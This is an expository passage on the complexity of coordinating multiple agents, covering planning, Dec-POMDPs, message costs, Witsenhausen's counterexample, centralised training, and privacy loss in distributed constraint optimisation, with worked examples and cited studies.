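Ronen Brafman and Carmel Domshlak found a similar result in 2008 for planning problems like those STRIPS was built to solve. *On the complexity of planning for agent teams* (2013), the longer version, starts with two extremes. If *n* agents are completely independent, a planner can solve *n* small problems. If they all interact tightly, it has to solve one problem *n* times as large, which can be exponentially harder.

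A planner can separate private actions, which affect no other agent, from public ones. Suppose 50 couriers each serve their own district and sometimes exchange parcels at a depot. Driving down a street is private, but leaving a parcel for another courier is public. The planner can first look for a consistent set of exchanges and then check whether each courier can fit its exchanges into a route, so it doesn't have to compare every combination of 50 complete routes.

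In their result, difficulty grows exponentially only with the treewidth of the graph of possible interactions (the induced width under the best elimination order) and the number of public actions the busiest agent must take, in the solution that keeps this number lowest. If both stay fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the number of agents (as a fixed power such as *n*² or *n*³). Planning for fifty couriers who rarely meet can therefore be easier than planning for five who exchange parcels all day.

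This upper limit on the work required does not guarantee a fast program. According to *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (2014), early planners that used this approach and split the search for compatible public actions among several agents performed poorly. Researchers then turned to A*, a standard search method.

### One computer can use the same shortcuts

These savings come from the structure of the problem, which a central controller can also use, so none of them requires more than one decision-maker. A single computer can hold all the tables for the ten-agent chain and do the nine eliminations itself. Brafman and Domshlak also applied their method to single-agent problems by treating parts of a problem as separate agents. This gave some of the strongest results then known on when single-agent planning is manageable.

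Guestrin and colleagues also compared their plan, which one program had computed in advance, with two methods in which each machine learned for itself while sharing rewards or estimates of value with its neighbours. The plan did better on both networks in the comparison, even in a version where the machines, like the separate learners, exchanged no messages while running.

Without a shortcut, spreading the work over more machines helps very little. Ten computers can check ten times as many joint actions as one, but if each agent has five possible actions, that is enough for only one more agent. So limited computation is a good reason to divide the calculation into parts, but not to give those parts different owners.

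Different goals can make the calculation harder. Suppose van A belongs to another company, which receives the A–B score. The company gets 4 under the best plan. If it falsely reports that A leaving late and B leaving early is worth 12 instead of 6, the planner chooses that arrangement, with C leaving late. The company then gets 6, but the true total falls from 11 to 9. Variable elimination finds the best plan only if the scores in the tables are reported truthfully, which is easier to arrange when all the agents share a goal.

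### What separate machines add

Several machines can work at the same time, even if one owner runs them all. In the star, nine processors can eliminate the nine outer agents at once. In the chain, two processors can start from opposite ends and finish in five rounds instead of nine. The speedup can be much larger for simulating a large network or searching for thousands of delivery routes.

A machine can also react faster if it doesn't have to wait for instructions. A warehouse truck moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres while waiting 0.2 seconds for an answer from a distant controller. If its own computer can decide to brake in 0.01 seconds, the truck travels 2 centimetres in that time. This is a strong reason to make the braking decision on the truck. A central planner can still choose the route and set the braking rule in advance. The truck then acts independently in the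 short run but not over longer periods, much like the parts Simon describes.

Giving agents local control can also make the group perform worse, even if they share a goal. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss in systems of four deteriorating components. Each component had its own agent, which learned when to inspect and repair it, and all the agents shared the same costs. The systems were small enough that the researchers could compute a nearly optimal central plan for comparison.

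When all four components had to work, the separate agents did on average 0.3% worse than the central plan. When any one working component was enough, they did on average 10.3% worse, and the best method did 6.3% worse. In both cases the agents did better than fixed maintenance rules that the researchers had tuned. The result may not carry over to much larger systems, where nobody can compute the central optimum for comparison.

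Backup components create a coordination problem. Suppose a site has two broken pumps and needs only one. Having a working pump is worth 10 and each repair costs 3, so one repair yields a net value of 7 and two yield 4. Some learning methods estimate the value of a joint action by adding up separate values for each agent. Such a method could correctly value repairing neither pump at 0 and repairing either one alone at 7, but it would then value repairing both at 14 instead of 4. Bhustali and colleagues show that methods of this type can be suboptimal when there are backups. Agents have less to coordinate when every component has to work.

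### Recent methods for large groups

Reinforcement learning has the same problem with joint actions. One way around it is to let each agent learn by itself and treat the others as part of its environment. This often works well when the agents are alike and get frequent rewards. But the other agents are learning too, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, so what an agent has learned about them may soon be out of date.

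Recent research has looked for methods with firmer guarantees, many of them for networks in which influence fades with distance. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) uses the condition that if two situations are identical within κ links of an agent, their values to that agent differ by at most *c*ρ^(κ+1), where *c* is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1.

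The usefulness of this condition depends heavily on ρ. If *c* is 1 and ρ is 0.5, an agent that looks three links away has an error of at most 0.0625. If ρ is 0.9, it has to look 26 links away for the same guarantee, which could cover the whole network. The paper proves that some fading follows whenever effects take time to spread and rewards are bounded, but does not prove a faster rate.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) provides a test that an agent can compute locally to decide whether it is using information from far enough away in the network. However, the learning procedure the paper analyses still relies on a quantity that agents cannot in general compute from local information. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) studies how quickly agents learn to maximize their long-run average reward when each uses information only from nearby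 agents. It notes that no one had established this for methods that rely on agents' influence on each other fading with distance.

These methods become impractical when almost everyone affects everyone else. But if the agents are interchangeable, a planner can count how many are in each condition without tracking which ones. A hundred agents that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but only 101 possible counts. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, learn a policy from a random sample of *k* agents. The gap between their policy and the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*, whatever the size of the whole group, so halving the gap takes a sample about four times as large.

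The guarantee applies to agents that share a goal and affect one another through a single global agent, such as a controller that tells robots which part of a warehouse to clean. The agents must be alike, though the model can include a limited number of types. Anand and colleagues describe their method as centralized because one program learns the policy from central information. The agents then choose their own actions. Here too, central planning avoids the exponential growth by using the structure of the problem.

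*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a harder version in which the global agent can see only *k* of the local agents at each step, even after learning is over. The method alternates between improving the global agent's policy and improving the policy shared by the local agents. This removes the exponential dependence on the number of actions, but it reaches only an approximate equilibrium, where neither policy can be improved much by itself, though changing both together might do much better.

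An equilibrium can also be easier to find when agents have different goals. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that needs a number of samples that depends on the largest number of actions available to any one agent. For ten agents with five actions each, that largest number is 5, while earlier guarantees for the same type of problem used the number of possible combinations of actions, which is 9,765,625. The method requires known rewards and a simulator that can be run from any state. It finds a shared plan under which no agent can expect to gain by deciding in advance to opt out, if each agent judges by the worst case within a set range.

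Such a plan may be far from the best one for the group, so part of the saving may come from accepting a lower standard. A central controller could accept that standard too. One computer could also run the method, since it learns about all the agents from the same batch of simulated samples.

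## Limits on communication

A central controller can use these computing shortcuts only if it has the input data. The simulation argument assumes that it does, but in practice sending the data takes time, energy and bandwidth.

### Two coins

Suppose agents A and B each toss a fair coin that the other can't see. Each must then say how the other's coin landed, and the team earns 10 points only if both are right. If they guess at random, each is right half the time and both are right a quarter of the time, so the team earns 2.5 points on average.

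Agreeing on a rule beforehand doubles this. If each agent names the side its own coin shows, both are right whenever the coins match, which is half the time, for an average of 5 points. Each agent is still right half the time, but now they are right at the same times. No rule can do better without a message, because A's coin carries no information about B's, so A can't be right more than half the time.

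If each agent sends the other its result, they always win. If each message reduces the team's payoff by *c*, the expected payoff is 10 − 2*c*, compared with 5 under the silent rule, so exchanging results is better when *c* is below 2.5. A single message doesn't make the team win more often. If only A reports its result, B always names A's coin correctly, but A is still right only half the time.

The agents can save money by letting silence mean heads and sending a message only for tails. They then send an average of one message per round instead of two, and communicating is worthwhile as long as each message costs no more than 5. This works only if no message gets lost and each agent knows when to stop waiting for one.

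A central controller also needs messages. If it runs on a third machine, the agents send it two reports and it sends back two orders. Without the silence trick, this setup is worthwhile only if *c* is below 1.25. Running the controller on A's machine instead would require one report from B and one order in return.

### A model of agents that see different things

The coin game has only one step. For problems with several steps, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defined the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the Markov decision process to several agents that share one reward but may each see something different. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives the example of two robots, such as rovers on Mars, that have to meet as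 soon as possible but cannot see each other.

| Part of the model | Meaning | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers | Two rovers |
| States | The situations the world can be in, including a starting one | The positions of both rovers on a grid |
| Actions | A set of choices for each agent | Moves to neighbouring squares |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each joint action is to lead from one state to another | A rover may fail to move and stay where it is |
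| Reward | One number for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action | A small penalty for every move |
| Observations | A set of things each agent may see | The rover's own coordinates |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each combination of observations is | Each rover always reads its own position correctly |
| Horizon | The number of steps | The time available |

An agent's plan, or local policy, gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make. A joint policy contains one such plan for each agent. One planner with full knowledge of the model can write all the plans in advance, so the agents have to work separately only when they carry them out.

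Even small problems have many possible plans. Suppose each of two agents has three actions and two possible observations, and acts three times. A plan specifies one action for the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible sequences of two observations. That makes seven choices, so each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans, and the two agents together have 2,187² = 4,782,969 possible pairs of plans. With a fourth step, each plan has 15 choices and there are about 206 trillion pairs.

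A controller that receives both agents' observations has even more plans to choose from, although the central problem is easier to solve. At each step it can receive any of four combinations of observations and choose any of nine joint actions. A plan consists of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 such choices, so there are 9²¹ plans, or about 10²⁰. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) makes the same comparison for four agents over ten steps, and the central plans again far outnumber the separate ones.

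### Why planning for separate agents is harder

A central controller can sum up everything it has seen as a probability for each state of the world. It can then choose the best action from that point on, without considering what it would have done if it had seen something else.

A planner for separate agents has to compare whole plans instead of choosing the best action for each situation separately. What A should do after seeing heads depends on what B will do after seeing heads and after seeing tails, because A doesn't know which B saw. B's best choices depend on A's in the same way. In the coin game, naming your own coin works if your partner does the same, but if your partner names the opposite of its coin, you should name the opposite of yours.

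Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least *K*. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as solving this problem. They proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, and at least as hard if the horizon may be longer. Both results hold even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state.

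NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. It is proven that no method can solve them all in polynomial time, whereas for many other hard problems this is only widely believed. Under a further standard assumption, the worst cases take more than exponential time. By comparison, the question is P-complete for a central controller that sees the whole state, so a computer can answer it in polynomial time. For one that sees only part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time.

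An earlier version of the paper, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), has a simpler proof for the case where some of the state may be hidden from everyone. The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard, tiling a huge square floor so that all neighbouring tiles fit, into a task for two agents. For a floor with about a million squares on each side, each coordinate needs only twenty binary digits, so the description of the task stays short. Each agent sees the coordinates of one random square, but not the other agent's, and names a type of tile for it. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if an agent puts the wrong tile in the starting corner.

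To be sure of avoiding the penalty, both agents must follow the same valid tiling of the whole floor, which has about a trillion squares. But a controller that sees both squares only needs to name two tiles that fit each other.

Dividing control can therefore make a problem much harder. In the delivery example, each van's best choice depended on only a few others, and one planner could still combine all the scores. Here the problem is hard because the agents can't combine what they see. The result applies to finding the best plans in the worst case. Following a finished plan may be easy, since an agent only has to look up its next action, and many real problems are easier than the tiling task. But Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 proof that approximating the best joint policy within a guaranteed margin is also NEXP-hard, so settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't remove the difficulty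 in general.

Most planners in use today do not guarantee an optimal joint plan. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) deals with problems where actions have no random effects. Even in these problems, the number of combined histories to consider grows exponentially because the starting state is uncertain. The paper's method instead searches for an equilibrium by improving one agent's plan while holding the others fixed.

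Such a method can get stuck. Suppose both agents in the coin game always say "heads". They win only if both coins land heads, which happens a quarter of the time. If A keeps saying "heads", B can't raise that chance whatever it does, and the same is true for A if B keeps saying "heads". They would have to change together to reach the rule that wins half the time.

### Free messages bring back the central problem

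Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model. They assumed that every message arrives instantly and without errors, and that agents can send everything they observe. They proved that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no policy beats one in which every agent reports every observation.

The proof resembles the simulation argument. Agents that have shared all their observations can work out what messages they would have sent under any other communication scheme, including one that involves silence or lying, and what each would have done in response. They can then take those actions, so they lose nothing by sharing everything. All the agents then have the same information, and planning for them is the same problem as planning for one central controller.

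The table shows how hard the planning question is in each case.

| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| The agents see the whole state only between them | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even between them, they see only part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody sees anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

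(NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.) Messages make no difference in the top row, where every agent already knows everything, or in the bottom row, where no agent has anything to report. Removing every sensor would put a team in the bottom row and make many Dec-POMDPs easier to plan for, but Pynadath and Tambe point out that the team would probably do worse.

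If communication is free and perfect, the result is the same whether one controller gives the orders or every agent works out the joint plan for itself, provided that the agents all break ties in the same way.

### What a message is worth

Communication usually has drawbacks. In an example from the 2000 paper, two robots pushing a box together lose pushing time when they communicate. Goldman and Zilberstein list other drawbacks, such as the bandwidth used, the computing needed to prepare a message and the risk of revealing information to a competitor.

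When sending messages carries a penalty, planning becomes as hard in the worst case as it is when agents can't communicate, because the penalty may be so high that they never do. If they sometimes communicate, the planner has to decide when each agent should send a message as well as how it should act.

In these models a message has no value in itself. It is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Pynadath and Tambe studied the case in which one agent finds out that the team has reached its goal and has to decide whether to tell the others. In a method that Jennings published in 1995, the agent always tells them. STEAM, a system that Tambe published in 1997, sends the message only if

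τ × *C*ₘ > *C*ₛ,

where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, *C*ₘ is the cost if they carry on regardless, and *C*ₛ is the cost of sending the message.

For example, suppose several robots are searching a building for a missing person and one of them finds the person. A wasted search by the others would lower the team's score by 20, and sending a message lowers it by 5. If there is a 30% chance that the others don't know, the message prevents an expected loss of 6, so the robot should send it. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 4, so the robot should stay silent.

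Pynadath and Tambe derived a more exact rule, which compares the team's expected reward with and without the message. They found that STEAM sent too many messages in a significant range of settings. But their rule has to consider every possible sequence of states and observations. With ten states, four combinations of observations and five steps, there can be 40⁵, or about 102 million, sequences. Deciding whether to send a message may therefore take more resources than sending it.

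Goldman and Zilberstein considered agents that together see the whole state and lose a fixed amount of reward each time they exchange messages. For these agents, no message gives a better result than their latest observations, though promises, instructions and feedback may make planning simpler. If longer messages reduced the reward more, a rover might send only one of its coordinates, or its distance from a landmark. A price in a market is also a short message, but Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that finding the best allocation can require a great deal of communication even with prices. Short messages can also omit something the receiver needs, which is a common problem when language-model agents summarise their work for one another.

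### Easier cases

The worst-case results assume that agents may affect each other in any way. Goldman and Zilberstein looked for restrictions that make planning easier.

The main condition is that neither agent's actions affect the other's movements or observations. Two rovers meet this condition if each moves over its own ground and observes only its own position. They do not meet it if both can push the same obstacle, or if one carries a torch that changes what the other can see.

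If the agents' combined observations also reveal the whole state, each agent can act on its current position and the time alone, without remembering how it got there. On a grid of 100 squares with ten steps, a rover's plan is then a table of 1,000 entries, one for each square at each step. Without this restriction, a plan may need an entry for every possible history. The restriction reduces the planning problem from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. The problem is still hard because the rovers share a reward, so the planner has to coordinate their plans.

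If there is also only one place to meet, such as the lander, and every move carries the same penalty, the problem becomes P-complete. Each rover can take the quickest route to the lander, and the planner can work out the two routes separately. Several possible meeting places make this harder, because a rover that keeps slipping on the way to one site may have reason to head for another without knowing what its partner is doing. If switching never improves the expected result, the planner can work out the best pair of routes for each site and choose the site with the highest value.

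A fixed meeting place partly replaces communication, much like the agreed rule in the coin game. A shared observation can do the same. For example, two rovers that both know the weather can agree beforehand to meet at one site if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Agents without a radio can also send information through their actions. If one rover can see where the other has parked, the choice of parking place can serve as a message. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a small problem that shows how much this complicates planning. The version below follows Lu and Li (2026), *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, except for the names "mover" and "guesser", which are added here.

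1. Chance draws a number *x*₀ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The mover sees *x*₀ exactly and may shift it by an amount *u*₁, giving *x*₁ = *x*₀ + *u*₁. This costs *k*²*u*₁².
3. The guesser sees *x*₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and names a number *u*₂. An error costs (*x*₁ − *u*₂)².

The mover and the guesser want to minimise the expected sum of the two costs. A central controller could reduce it to zero by leaving the number alone and naming *x*₀. The mover could do the same by sending the guesser one accurate message. Without a message, the mover has to choose between saving effort and shifting the number to where the guesser can recognise it.

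Under central control, problems with linear effects, squared costs and bell-curve noise have a linear solution, in which the best action is a fixed multiple of the estimated state. According to *Local Optimality of Almost Piecewise-Linear Quantizers for Witsenhausen's Problem* (2016), Witsenhausen gave the first example of a team problem of this type where the best rule is not linear.

His rule shifts every positive number to σ and every negative number to −σ. In the standard test case, with *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5, the guesser only has to tell 5 from −5, which is easy when the noise is about 1. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) compares the costs of this and other rules.

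| Rule | Cost of shifting | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Witsenhausen's two points | 0.404 | 0.000002 | 0.404 |
| Later numerical rule | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.167 |
| Central controller | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best linear rule, the mover hardly changes the number, and the guesser has to cope with the noise. Later researchers improved on Witsenhausen's rule by using more than two levels. The mover then doesn't have to shift each number as far, but the guesser makes a few more errors.

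Lu and Li worked out exactly when a linear rule is best. It is always best if σ is at most 0.5. For larger σ, it is best only if *k* is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. For σ = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98. The standard test case has a *k* far below that, so a nonlinear rule is best. The same is true of *k* = 1 with σ = 5, which the 2025 paper treated as a linear case, although the gain from a nonlinear rule may be very small there.

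They also proved that, below the threshold, no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces is exactly optimal for the mover, and the same is true of rules in a much wider class of well-behaved functions. A simple rule may still be very close to optimal.

The difficulty persists when some details of the example change. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, tried versions with bounded noise and with an adversary who chooses the disturbance. In both, rules that shift numbers to a few fixed levels could beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai also argue that the core difficulty remains if the mover has a separate channel to the guesser.

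The trouble arises because the mover's action affects what the guesser sees, but the guesser doesn't know what the mover knew. Lu and Li write that Ho and Chu had shown that linear rules remain best in problems of this type if each agent knows everything known to the agents whose actions affect what it sees. The mover and the guesser have exactly the same goal, so a conflict of interest doesn't cause the difficulty.

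### Central training with separate execution

When agents can't communicate freely during deployment, a developer can still pool their information during training. Reinforcement learning researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution. Agents usually train in a simulator, where the training program has access to the true state and to every agent's observations and actions. Once deployed, each agent acts only on its own observations and any messages it receives. Amato traces the idea to economists and control theorists who, from the 1950s onwards, worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member a part.

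Training a central controller and then splitting it into separate agents is difficult because the controller can learn rules that the agents can't follow on their own. In the coin game, a central controller learns to have A name B's coin, but A can't follow that rule without seeing B's coin. The training has to search for rules that each agent can follow alone.

In one common approach, each agent has its own policy, and a program called a "critic" estimates how good the agents' choices are. The critic may use all the information in the simulator. Developers use the critic's estimates to adjust each policy during training, then discard the critic before deployment.

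Another approach learns a score for each agent's possible actions and combines the scores into one for the team. In a method called QMIX, raising one agent's score never lowers the team's, so when each agent chooses its own highest-scoring action, the team's score is also the highest possible.

This works less well when the value of an action depends on what another agent does at the same time. In the earlier example of the two broken pumps, a repair is worthwhile only if the other agent isn't also making one. QMIX cannot represent such values exactly, though it may still learn to send only one agent.

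Central training is now the standard approach for agents with a shared goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey of transport applications, both call it the dominant approach. *ACPO* (2026), which presents a new central training method, explains that central control during operation is impractical for many real systems, such as power grids and traffic signals.

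The most popular approach is not the best for every task. In the September 2026 version of his introduction, Amato notes that agents that learn separately sometimes do just as well or better. Under mild assumptions, methods with a central critic and methods with a separate critic for each agent are equivalent in theory. One reason separate learners can do well is that in these studies they usually run the same algorithm and update at the same time, which is already a form of coordination. Giving a critic more information can even hurt, because a critic for many agents may have too much to process, and one that judges actions by the true state can mislead agents that cannot see that state. *Coordination Matters* (2026) accordingly tests cooperative agents with central control, central training and fully separate learning.

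Agents can also learn when to communicate. Amato describes a method called Variance Based Control, in which an agent asks for information only if its two best actions are close in value. The others reply only if their answer would change the comparison. This applies the principle that a message is worth sending only if it may change what somebody does.

Central training moves most of the communication to the training phase, when it is easier, but doesn't remove the need for it. Somebody still has to build an accurate simulator or collect the agents' data in one place. According to the transport survey, this may not be feasible where the data has to stay private.

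## Limits on sharing private information

Some data would be easy to send to a central controller, but its owners do not want to send it. *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who has to find a meeting time with a professor and another student, and who wants the meeting as much as they do. Agreeing on a time is worth $5,000 to the student. Hiding that 10 a.m. is taken is worth $2,000, because the student has a second job then and wants to keep it private.

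### Constraint problems with several owners

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints that rule out some combinations. In *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (1998), Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues studied a version in which different agents hold the variables and constraints.

The meeting of Ana, Ben and Cleo becomes such a problem if a cost of 5 or more counts as "busy".

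| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | free | busy | free | busy |
| Ben | busy | free | free | free |
| Cleo | busy | free | free | free |

Each agent has one variable, the slot in which its principal will turn up. All three agents know the constraint that these slots must be the same. Only Ana's agent knows the constraints that rule out slots 2 and 4 for her.

Here the knowledge is divided among the agents from the start, whereas in parallel computing an engineer chooses how to split a problem to solve it faster. Yokoo and colleagues give three reasons why the agents might not send all their knowledge to a leader. Sending it may take too many messages. An agent may store a constraint as a complicated internal program, which it would first have to translate into a form that others can use. And the agents' owners may object for privacy or security reasons, for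 instance when each agent acts as one person's secretary.

Distributed constraint optimisation replaces the yes-or-no constraints with costs, and the agents look for the combination with the lowest total. In the standard model, each constraint has a single cost that counts equally for everyone. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2014) extends this model to cases where the same joint choice costs each agent a different amount, as in the original meeting table. The agents could fit such a problem into the standard model by adding up their costs beforehand, but this would reveal their preferences. In the extended model, the agents still collaborate and follow the agreed procedure even when they end up worse off.

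### Passing a proposal along a chain

Yokoo and colleagues describe a simple procedure called synchronous backtracking. The agents agree on an order, and each one in turn either adds its own choice to a partial solution or sends the partial solution back. The procedure works as follows when the order is Ana, Ben, Cleo.

1. Ana's agent proposes slot 1, the first slot in which she is free.
2. Ben is busy then, so his agent sends the proposal back.
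3. Ana's agent skips slot 2, when she is busy, and proposes slot 3.
4. Ben is free, so his agent passes the proposal on to Cleo's.
5. Cleo is free too, and all three now have a time.

The procedure finds a slot if there is one, but only one agent works at a time. In a faster version, asynchronous backtracking, all the agents choose at once and revise their choices as messages arrive.

The agents have leaked information without sending anyone a calendar. Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama (2002) point out in *Secure Distributed Constraint Satisfaction* that an agent reveals that its user is free on a date by proposing it, and that its user is busy by declining it. Ana's agent now knows that Ben is busy in slot 1. Ben's agent knows that Ana is free in slot 1. If it also knows that her agent tries the slots in order, it can infer that she is busy in slot 2.

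A proposal leaks private information even if it fails. *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with three students who have to meet in London, Madrid or Rome. Their combined travel costs would be $230 for London, $910 for Madrid or $690 for Rome. Each student also puts a price on revealing each travel cost, which could give away where they live. These prices add up to $260 for the London costs and $400 for the costs of all three cities. A search that tries London first and stops there reaches the same decision as one that compares every city, with $140 less in lost privacy. Savaux and colleagues found that agents that weigh such losses before each proposal can reduce them considerably without making the solution much worse.

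### Measuring a leak

Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, proposed a general way to measure privacy loss. A person's private information is one of several possible states, and each observer gives every state a probability. A function *V* turns these probabilities into a number for how comfortable the person is with what others know. The privacy loss is *V* before the agents communicate minus *V* afterwards.

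Suppose a meeting can take place at 9 a.m. or 4 p.m. A person may be free at both times, at neither, or at only one of them, which makes four states. An observer who knows nothing gives each state a probability of 1/4. If the person's agent reports that 9 a.m. is impossible, two states remain. If *V* is the number of states that the observer still considers possible, it falls from 4 to 2, so the loss is 2. If *V* is the chance that the observer guesses the state wrongly, it falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so the loss is 1/4.

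Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, use a form of the measure that suits calendars. An observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a given slot is busy, and the leak is

Σ over all slots of |belief afterwards − 0.5|.

A definite answer about one slot moves the belief from 0.5 to 0 or 1 and leaks 0.5. Sharing a full four-slot calendar leaks 4 × 0.5 = 2. A hint that moves the belief only to 0.7 leaks 0.2.

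The next table applies this to the meeting, counting only what each agent learns for certain about each of the others.

| Procedure | Total leak |
|---|---|
| Everyone learns only that slot 3 suits all three | 3 |
| Synchronous backtracking | 4.5 |
| Ben's and Cleo's agents send their calendars to Ana's, which announces the slot | 6 |
| Every agent sends its calendar to every other | 12 |

The chosen slot alone leaks 3, because each of three agents learns one fact about each of two people. Backtracking also leaks the three facts about slots 1 and 2. In this example, backtracking leaks less than a central solver, but a distributed procedure in which the agents exchange full calendars leaks twice as much as a central solver.

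### Whether distributed algorithms leak less

Agents that search for the lowest total cost usually have to exchange costs as well as proposals. In synchronous branch and bound, each agent adds its cost to a running total and passes it on, and the last agent sends the complete total back. The others can then abandon any option whose running total already exceeds the best complete total so far.

For slot 3 of the original table, Ana's agent passes on a cost of 2, Ben's passes on a running total of 4, and Cleo's returns a final total of 5. Ben's agent sees Ana's cost of 2 and can subtract 4 from 5 to find that Cleo's is 1. It can do the same for slots 1 and 2, each of which sets a new best total when the agents try it, so it ends up with six of the eight numbers in the other two rows. A central solver would have learned all eight, but Ana's and Cleo's agents would have learned only the chosen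 slot. When the agents pass totals to each other instead, Ana's and Cleo's also learn the other two people's combined cost for each of three slots.

Maheswaran and colleagues tested this with three agents that had to schedule two meetings. Each person's private information was how much they valued keeping each time slot free. The researchers scaled the losses so that 0 means nobody learned anything and 1 means everybody learned everything. Under central control, one agent learns everything about the other two, so the loss is two out of a possible six, or 0.33. In OptAPO, a distributed algorithm in which agents begin by showing their constraints to their neighbours, the loss was at least 0.67. In synchronous branch and bound, it ranged from about 0.45 to 0.9 on five of the six versions of *V* they tried.

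Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2006) conclude in the longer journal version, *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, that dividing the work does not by itself protect privacy better than central control. The agents also have to be uncertain about how the constraints connect them. The choice of *V* matters too. If *V* is the chance that an observer guesses wrong, the observer has to narrow 10,000 possible states down to 20 before *V* falls by 5%. An observer can therefore learn a great deal with almost no measured loss of privacy.

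Greenstadt, Pearce and Tambe (2006), in *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization*, asked whether newer algorithms had the same weakness. An earlier draft, *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005), gives results for seven scheduling scenarios with three or four agents. On the main measure, two algorithms, DPOP and Adopt, leaked less than half as much as a central solver, while synchronous branch and bound often leaked more. In DPOP, separate agents carry out variable elimination, the method from the delivery-van example, and each sends the next a table of the lowest costs it can achieve. In Adopt, agents send single proposals and costs without waiting for one another.

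Adopt's irregular timing helps protect privacy because an agent that receives a total often can't tell whose costs are in it. In one scenario, the privacy loss was 0.18 with Adopt, 0.28 when the agents knew whose costs each message contained, and 0.33 with the central solver. A programmer can accidentally weaken this protection by setting up Adopt to subtract every reward from the same large number, because the size of a total then shows how many people's figures it includes.

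These results assume that the agents reason in fairly simple ways. Greenstadt and colleagues also ran DPOP on every possible set of inputs and checked which sets could have produced the messages each agent received. An agent that could do this would learn about as much as under central control, or more. So DPOP's advantage depends on how hard the other agents try to work out the secrets.

The average privacy loss also doesn't show how much each agent learns. The central solver's average loss is 1/*N* for *N* agents, so it falls as the group grows, even though one agent still knows everything. When Greenstadt and colleagues looked only at the agent that learned most, every distributed algorithm did better than the central solver. But the distributed algorithms also spread privacy loss unevenly. With the agents in a chain, the one at the top lost no privacy in either Adopt or DPOP, and the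 one at the bottom lost the most. A person who fears that one party will collect everybody's data may therefore prefer a distributed algorithm, though perhaps not if their agent is at the bottom of the chain.

### Computing with data that nobody can read

Secure computation offers stronger protection by letting several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. Suppose three servers, run by different organisations, must add up the costs of slot 3, which are 2 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for Cleo. Each person's agent splits its number into three parts between 0 and 99. Two parts are random, and the third is chosen so that all three add up to the original number once the hundreds are dropped.

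| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum | Hundreds dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 41 | 73 | 88 | 202 | 2 |
| Ben | 15 | 60 | 27 | 102 | 2 |
| Cleo | 90 | 34 | 77 | 201 | 1 |
| Total | 146 | 167 | 192 | 505 | 5 |

Each server sees one column of random-looking numbers, adds it up and publishes the total. Together the three totals give the answer, 5. The servers could work out Ana's cost only if all three pooled their columns. Any two would still be missing one part of it, which could be any number from 0 to 99.

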